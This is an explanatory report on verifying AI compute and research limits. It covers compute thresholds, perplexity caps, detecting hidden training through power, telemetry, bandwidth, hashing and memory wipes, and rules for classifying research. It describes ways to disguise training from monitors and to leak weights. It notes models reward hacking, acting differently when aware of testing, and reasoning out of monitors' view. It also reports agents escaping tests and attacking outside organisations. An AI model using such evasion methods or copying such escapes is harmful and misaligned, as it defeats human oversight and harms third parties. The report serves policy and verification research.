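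*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows the size of the error. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the work of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the announcement, Nesov considered a figure four times smaller and halved the estimate of the number of chips. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic, which most chips perform about twice as fast as 16-bit, and had probably also misjudged how efficiently the chips ran and how much text the model learned from. Someone who knew exactly how many chips had run, and for how long, could still miscount the operations by a factor of two if they didn't know which arithmetic the chips used.

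Analysts had applied assumptions from familiar cases to an unfamiliar one, as American analysts did when they overestimated Soviet test yields. If a treaty had capped training at 10^26, a rival government using such estimates could have accused the United States of a violation when the company was within the limit. Nesov did note that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more.

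The disclosure also mattered for state laws, because the compute thresholds in California and New York would exclude any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had come to account for most of the growth in capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if nothing slowed its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and generating data.

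Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A year earlier, Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower one would cover more models than regulators could examine. Anthropic's recommendation is meant to catch every capable model. A single threshold could do that and keep the regulator's workload manageable only while the most capable models were also the ones trained with the most compute.

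Small training runs create another problem for a treaty. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a state could train a dangerous model on fewer chips than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP to train with the newest methods.

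### Perplexity as an alternative limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the model instead of the compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. After pre-training, the developer records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

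loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI published the loss, or log-perplexity, of its models on text from the company's own code. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model.

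Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

A limit based on loss would avoid the argument over which operations count, and better algorithms would not erode it, because they lower loss just as more compute does. Better algorithms may already have lowered it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining might be stalling, but *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from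 2022 to 2025.

Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything a model gains afterwards. The scores below for OpenAI's own models show how large those gains can be. They come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

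| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more able model.

Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer near the limit could change how it ends pre-training, or train the model partly on a different objective, so that the measured loss looked worse but the finished model was just as good. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. But it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to look weak on tests of the finished model.

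Kaplan's remaining objection was that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because models can learn to exploit badly designed rewards. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pre-training behaved somewhat better. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. He also conceded one of OpenAI's main worries, that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

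Comparing companies would also be difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to a shared limit than it was. The companies also use different test texts. Anthropic's published losses, which range from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased one, cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Governments could agree on a common text and measure loss per character, but they would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that had it could train on it or tune its results to it.

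Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's research is done by AI. It also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. An American company might accept such evaluators from an American organisation, but evaluators from China could learn what a rival developer would most like to know.

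## Technical attempts to tell AI training from inference, 2024 to 2026

Compute limits and tests of finished models cannot detect a training run that nobody has declared. To detect one, a verifier would first have to find out which chips are training models and which are only running finished ones. Researchers call this workload classification, which means inferring from measurements or records what kind of job a set of chips is running. Their methods range from reading records that cloud companies already keep to copying all the data that enters and leaves a data centre.

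### Cloud company records

Many developers rent their chips from companies that record who the customer is, how many chips the customer booked and for how long, and how much data moved between the servers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using these records to catch a developer who splits one large training job into many small ones. Banks similarly look for customers who split a large transfer to stay below a reporting limit.

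The method first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the rate of data exchange between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". The method then adds up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged data. Suppose developers must report any training above 10^26 operations, and a customer runs 20 jobs of 6 × 10^24 operations each. Each job is far below the limit, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26, so the method flags the customer for inspection.

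Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, because training still needs the same operations, speed and exchange of data. They concede that the detection method would fail if the pieces of a job could train almost independently. Researchers have already cut the exchange of data about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion weights.

Seferis and Fist argue for the method but do not test it on real records. Its low thresholds would also flag much inference. They suggest a first filter of about 10^24 operations, which the 5,000-chip cluster described earlier would soon pass whether it was running training or inference. They accept these false alarms because few companies work at this scale and an unnecessary inspection costs little. That is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but less so for rival governments. A state that owns its data centres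 would also keep the records used to check its own activity.

### Power readings

A verifier who distrusts the operator's records could clamp a meter around the data centre's power cable to look for signs of training. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, a cycle that repeats roughly once a second. Their power draw falls by about 30% during each exchange. Chips running inference for customers have no such common rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

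Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to find the rhythm that training steps create in a datacentre's power use. This rhythm can drift because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links get congested. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady training runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. The new program detected at least 96% even with heavy drift, using five minutes of readings from a meter that takes two or more a second. It raised a false alarm on 1% of the inference readings.

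A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a whole day's readings, which cut the chance of wrongly flagging an honest facility to about 0.1%. They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most successful hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped however long the verifier watched. In an experiment with a very small model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

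These detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference simulation. Some genuine inference also has a rhythm, such as when servers process a large batch of documents together. If operators install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, the batteries could hide the rhythm unless the verifier put a second meter behind them. And if a treaty allowed small training runs, permitted and forbidden runs would both show up as training.

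A meter is even less useful for measuring how much computing took place. The same researchers studied this in a second paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. The relationship is roughly:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The verifier knows only the total energy. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the numbers it multiplies and the format in which it stores them, and the operator controls all of these. The same reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

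Kimpson and colleagues measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. One schedule they constructed hid work equal to at least 41%. If the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the parties accepted the tightest of the other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%. For the 5,000-chip cluster, 5.9% of full speed is about 2.5 × 10^22 operations a day. Hidden work at that rate would reach the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty in about 40 days.

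### Measurements on each chip

Measuring each chip gives a clearer signal but requires access to the servers. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which ordinary inference does not do. Memory speed is the main limit on how fast this update runs, so the chip draws noticeably less power during it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted these into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of them at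 least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule written for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%, but the rule may work less well against disguises they have not thought of.

The probe could also expose the design of a company's models, since other researchers have used similar signals to work out a neural network's design. An honest company would therefore have a reason to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

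Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar figures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such figures once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the program to catch them. It caught an average of 95% of runs that used an unfamiliar kind of disguise, but only 43 to 87% when they had designed the disguise by studying how an earlier version of the program worked.

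These are good results for a research project, but the program wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, and monitoring would involve many chips. In a data centre with 10,000 chips all running inference, it would mislabel about 300 at any moment. A verifier could look for patterns across chips and over time, and Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to detect, at 99.6% or better.

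The more serious problem is that the operator's own software reports the figures, so an operator could invent them or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if special hardware protects the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues note in their second paper that such protection does not yet exist.

### Limits on data between groups of chips

A verifier could also try to make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips per group. Each group could run a model for customers on its own, but the groups could not easily train one model together.

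In a large training run, several copies of the model train on different text and must keep sharing their updates. If the model has a trillion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, one complete update is 2 terabytes, and sharing one every ten seconds takes 200 gigabytes a second. If the same chips instead produced a million tokens of output a second, at four bytes each, they would send only 4 megabytes a second, or 1/50,000 as much.

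That gap shrinks if the copies work separately for longer. Sharing updates 500 times less often cuts the average data rate to 400 megabytes a second, 100 times what inference needs. A limit of 10 megabytes a second could still be effective. One update would take 200,000 seconds (2.3 days) to send, while the developer would want to send one every 83 minutes. If the chips had to wait for each update, training would take about 40 times as long. But another hundredfold reduction in the average data rate would close the gap, and Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, thinks reductions of that size are plausible with further research.

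Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between servers, using two servers with two chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as text inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second, closer to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so honest operators would need an exception for it. When the servers shared training updates only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

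Their monitor was software on machines that the operator would control, so the operator could easily fake its reports. They mention that another group, Amodo, has prototyped a limit in networking hardware. They did not test reinforcement learning, which they expect to need much less communication between servers.

The method also does not restrict training inside a single group. At the speeds used earlier, 128 chips perform about 4.4 × 10^21 operations a day, so they would pass the draft treaty's threshold for declaring a training run in just over two days and its ceiling of 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months. A bandwidth limit therefore suits a treaty aimed at the largest models better than one with a ceiling this low.

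### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Unlike a bandwidth limit, a more intrusive method checks what the data contain. The operator declares which model its servers are running, and network taps (devices that copy the data passing through a cable) record what goes in and out. The verifier reruns a random sample of the recorded requests on the declared model in a separate secure cluster and compares the answers with the recorded ones. Training updates or another model's answers would not match.

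Even an honest operator's answers do not always match exactly when a verifier reruns the computation. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can lead the model to choose a different word. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest operator could hide data among them. Clymer puts this tolerance at about 1% of output in current prototypes, which would allow about 1 kilobyte a second of hidden data on a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second. Clymer thinks the share would have to fall below 0.01% to stop reinforcement learning.

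The verifier's cluster also needs the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Clymer agreed with a reader that this was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model so that the verifier handles only a part that is useless by itself. Scher and Thiergart would use a cluster that both sides trust, but they call that "a tall order".

Recomputation can also help a verifier account for a data centre's time. The verifier re-runs some of the declared work to measure how many chip-hours it takes, then estimates how many the whole declared workload should have used. Any large remainder in the data centre's chip-hours needs explaining. Clymer wants the declared work to account for more than 95% of the computing. Even then, 5% of the 5,000-chip cluster's work would add up to 10^24 operations in about four months.

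### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Few companies would give a rival government copies of their customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the verifier only fingerprints, or hashes, of the data. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can practically recover the data from it or find different data with the same hash.

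A device at the data centre's external connection would hash all traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier could later choose a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for recomputation. The operator could not substitute more innocuous data, because its hash would not match.

The verifier would not need to check everything:

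chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic there is.

Neither side would have to trust a chip the other supplied. Simple optical splitters would give both sides a copy of the signals, so the operator could confirm that the verifier received only hashes. The device would also rewrite details such as the timing of messages, which could otherwise carry hidden information.

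If recomputation is inexact, an operator could still hide data in the output, about 0.1 bits per token by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could together leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, which assumes that every chip is busy and that the operator controls all the output. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released some that supposedly slows inference only slightly.

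So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of training from leaving the building unnoticed, so even a perfect one would not reveal training inside. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other connection.

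### Regular memory wipes

Training builds on earlier results, so the chips must keep the latest weights somewhere. If the verifier could make an operator erase its servers every few minutes, hidden training would keep losing its progress. Inference could resume once the operator reloaded the approved model, though customers would face an interruption.

Clymer describes a way to check that a server's memory has been wiped. The server fills its memory with random-looking data that both sides can calculate from a shared starting number. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. Calculating them takes time, so the server can answer quickly only if it has stored them. If the data fills the memory, there is no room for hidden weights.

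The check has to account for nearly all of the chips' memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes, and a small model of 1 gigabyte takes up only 0.005% of that. Clymer doubts that a verifier could be that precise, because some of the memory may be visible only to the chip's maker.

The wipes would also work best alongside a bandwidth limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, an operator would need more than eight hours to load even 3 gigabytes of new weights. A wipe every few minutes would erase the weights before they finished loading, but a daily wipe would leave the operator most of the day to use them.

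### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that it had run a declared model on certain inputs, or trained a model in a declared way, without showing anyone the weights or the data. This would avoid the dispute over secrets that recomputation causes, but producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than the training or inference itself.

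These proofs are better at showing that chips did a particular computation than that they did nothing else. A developer could honestly prove that its chips had answered a million questions without revealing what they did for the rest of the day. In their second paper, Kimpson and colleagues point out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and they cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computation. Another kind of proof establishes a minimum amount of declared work, but a treaty limit needs a maximum for all work. Proofs could still help account for chip-hours if the verifier had a reliable estimate of the chips' total capacity.

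### Why rollouts look like ordinary inference

Most of these methods look for chips updating a model's weights or sharing the updates. A chip that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning is doing inference, so a power probe would find no weight update. The chip also sends little data to other chips, so a bandwidth limit hardly affects it.

The updates need not happen on the same chips as the rollouts, so a data centre could generate only rollouts and leave the updates to a much smaller site that the inspectors did not know about. Clymer thinks a state might manage to hide about 5% of its computing, and notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment had a typical error of 15%. Clymer therefore expects current verification methods to do little to slow reinforcement learning.

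A verifier could use some differences between training and inference. During training, the model that generates rollouts keeps changing, so the operator has to load new weights repeatedly, and the rollouts would not match the declared model when the verifier recomputed them. This is why Clymer emphasizes accurate recomputation, frequent wipes and a full account of the servers' work.

Recomputation can show which model produced a text, but not how the text will be used. If a developer uses its declared model to write training data for another model, every recomputed answer will still match the original.

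### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could use these methods. Much of the evidence comes from small experiments, and some of the methods have been proposed but not built.

| Method | What researchers have tested | What remains untested | Judgements of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | None of it | The whole method | Seferis and Fist: probably feasible and practical |
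| Data-centre power meter | Simulated readings | A real data centre | Kimpson and colleagues: a promising part of verification. Scher and Thiergart: classifying work by power is likely difficult |
| Probes and readings on chips | One chip with a probe; nine chip models with built-in readings | Readings that an operator cannot forge | Rahman and Tajdari: viable if hardware protects the readings |
| Bandwidth limits | Four chips with a software monitor | Large clusters and reinforcement learning | Sarbakysh and Moskvin: promising. Clymer: ready within a year, but not enough alone |
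| Recomputation | Prototypes that tolerate about 1% mismatch | A tolerance below 0.01% | Clymer: probably workable |
| Fingerprinting | A software simulation | The device itself | Cankaya and colleagues: a demonstration would take a small team a few months |
| Memory wipes | No prototype that meets Clymer's standard | Wiping nearly all memory every few minutes | Clymer: maybe impractical |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, though they thought physical inspections could often replace them. In July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expected that states could get around chip-based and device-based methods until research had advanced substantially. They considered whistleblower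 programmes and staff interviews closer to ready because these need no new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers imagine different opponents. Seferis and Fist imagine a customer who rents chips from a cooperative company, while Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that owns the data centre and can spend heavily on deceiving inspectors. The researchers also want to stop different things. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit against training in which chips constantly share updates, while Clymer is mainly worried about reinforcement learning.

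Clymer originally called it an open question whether governments could put effective methods in place at short notice. In a later, more hopeful note, Clymer expected prototypes of some within months. Clymer also guessed that strict recomputation, frequent wipes or a nearly complete account of the servers' work would each delay developers by at least a year while they looked for new training methods. This guess assumes that AI systems do not speed up the search. If they do, Clymer sees no fundamental reason why limits on communication would have to slow AI research.

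## Separating permitted AI research from forbidden AI research, 2025 to 2026

A limit on training runs would leave developers free to look for better ways to train. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang", in which companies accumulate unused improvements and then advance suddenly when they are allowed to train again. A rival could also steal the improvements in the meantime. Some proposals therefore limit capabilities research (research that makes AI models more capable) while allowing safety research and service to customers.

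These proposals are part of a debate about "pacing", or delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't.

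### Why research is hard to classify

Serving a customer involves a request from outside the company and a reply, but an internal experiment has no outside party, and the people running it may have several aims. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots much more useful. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios, predicts that most research will mix safety and capability. A regulator would find the two hard to separate, partly because the company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does.

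The size of an experiment also doesn't reliably indicate its importance. Suppose an experiment of 10^20 FLOP, which the 5,000-chip cluster described earlier could run in under a minute, reveals a change that cuts the compute needed for training by 10%. On a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the change would save 10^25 FLOP, or 100,000 times what the experiment used. Developers would normally test such a change at larger scales before relying on it, and the compute for those tests would lower this ratio.

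Some evidence suggests that many useful discoveries require little compute. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading models and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in a single server.

### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

The most detailed attempt to draw the line is Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on November 17. They would have each AI company report how it divides its compute and then shift some of it away from capabilities research. The company would first log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. Other details would depend on the kind of work:

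| Kind of work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference, such as staff coding tools and rollouts | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
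| Monitoring for misuse | The owner, the model, the amount of text and the work being monitored |

The company would also keep transcripts of inference, except for customers whose data it has promised not to store.

AI and human reviewers would then classify the work. Anything with "any positive capabilities effects" would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. This would include experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Rollouts for a more capable model would therefore count, whether they are considered training or inference.

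Dean and Larsen admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little so long as a company can't use its supposedly harmless internal compute to greatly improve its models. That is a reasonable aim for a policy meant to slow progress overall, but an auditor ruling on a single experiment would still need to know whether it is permitted.

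In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2% serves customers but also produces material the company trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. With pacing, that total falls to 20%, while service to customers rises from 19% to 51% and research without capability benefits rises from 4% to 11%.

The 2% covers only answers that the company already trains on. If the company later trained on other saved answers, its earlier disclosures would become wrong, though they were accurate when it published them.

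The company might publish a disclosure every two weeks, giving its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in this category were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45% for one disclosure and close to 100% over a year. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's description.

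Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures in documents where false statements are punishable, first the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires and later financial reports. An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that staff could hide work from executives. A company could also mislead without lying outright, by moving research onto another firm's chips or describing it generously.

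They concede that companies trying hard to evade this basic scheme could do so. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the percentage measures. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) discusses a cap of 15% of compute on capabilities research. If the error were six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. A measurement with that much error might be tolerable for slowing an industry down, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

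They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would bring a one-year delay to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

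The broad definition can hurt safety work. Under a tight cap, a safety project that happens to improve the model competes for compute with research meant only to improve it, and a company short of compute might drop the safety project first. The audit also exposes a company's code and datasets, which are among the most valuable things it owns, because the auditor needs to see them to check the classification.

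Westover and Sheffield published their definition of capabilities work on the same day that Dean and Larsen published theirs. They wanted a definition that companies could not avoid by redescribing their projects, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves room for safety research and lets the public use and learn about new models. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if auditors find the definition too hard to apply.

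They would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than allow work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's findings. A cap on total research compute could still slow a company that runs thousands of experiments by forcing it to run fewer. The cap would do much less to stop a state from running a few well-chosen experiments in secret.

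### Publishing the research or changing where compute goes

The AI Futures Project's August proposal is meant to avoid classifying research as permitted or forbidden. The government would set minimum shares of compute that each leading company must use to serve outside customers (for example, 70%) and to do safety research that it makes public (for example, 25%). With those figures, at most 5% would be left for everything else, including capabilities research.

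Auditors would check that the company published the results and nearly all of the code from the 25% of compute, without having to decide whether the work was safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. The government could start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it if the rule worked.

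Publication would make some safety research worse. Researchers may need the company's newest model and production code to test a safeguard properly, but the company would not want to use them if publication would expose them. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. Each exemption would restore some of the secrecy that publication was meant to remove. In its model, the group assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, doubling the effective allowance.

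The requirement to serve customers has a loophole too. An outside firm could buy access to the model, use it to generate training data and sell that data back to the company. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy data generated by AI elsewhere or train on their customers' data. Auditors would then have to check where training data came from as well as how the company used its chips.

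The group also considered allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would limit how much the newest models could speed up that research. But auditors would have to judge when a model was assisting research, and Lifland notes that they would still have to account for all of a company's compute to make sure newer models were not running elsewhere. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

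The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a plan for AI systems that automate AI research. The government would first specify which automated activities were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would intervene only after a company passed a threshold, by giving the company incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers and developing applications, or towards making further automation safer.

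This would do less harm if the risks proved small. IFP stresses that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. A summary of the recommendations in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says it is unclear how far automated research would speed up AI or create severe risks, but supports preparing anyway, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

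The AI Futures Project gives a good reason not to rely on waiting for a chosen milestone. By the time people agreed that AI had reached it, AI might already have passed a more dangerous one. The Institute for Progress would also still need a definition, because someone must decide which research is riskiest before there can be an incentive to leave it.

### Banning kinds of research

Besides relocating compute and capping training, the MIRI draft treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. New training algorithms would be an obvious example of the first kind, and the second could include training methods that get round a limit on data transfer between groups of chips.

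A ban by subject would cover the small experiments that a compute cap misses, but it would be much harder to verify. A forbidden algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard, need only one server to test, and fit in a short file. The draft combines legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification, but any verification thorough enough to find a forbidden idea in a laboratory's research could also reveal that idea to the inspector. The trade-off between transparency and security would be severe if the inspector came from a rival country.

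The ban would also cover some research that people want for safety, because researchers trying to understand why a model works may discover how to improve it. The treaty's parties could license such projects individually, but officials would then have to predict each project's results. Supporters answer that superintelligence would be dangerous enough to justify losing some useful science. Whether they are right depends on how great the danger is, and defining research better can't settle that.

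### What could stand in for intent

The Biological Weapons Convention separates permitted from forbidden work by its purpose. The AI proposals instead rely on features that an auditor can check, mainly scale, openness and random sampling.

Scale is the easiest criterion to measure, but relying on it leaves the same gap as in biology. A small AI experiment can produce a method that the developer later uses at full scale, just as a small biological sample can later become a large stock.

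Openness works better between companies than between governments. Tucker proposed declaring every biodefence project, and the AI Futures Project would go further by having AI companies publish their results too. A company gains little from a discovery that its competitors also receive. But governments might worry that published safety research would show an enemy how to defeat their safeguards, much as they worry about revealing gaps in their biodefences. The AI Futures Project thinks publishing all US AI research would be less desirable if the United States did it alone than if it were part of an international deal.

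Random sampling may work better for AI than for biology. Mahley objected in 2001 that inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list of laboratories. An AI company's logs could give auditors something close to a full list of its work. Hardware monitoring or a count of the company's chips would have to confirm that nothing was missing, because auditors could not sample a project run on chips outside the logs.

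### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

Regulators in Europe are already arguing about where research ends. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

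The EU's AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the investigation on October 14. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin that day that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

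Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

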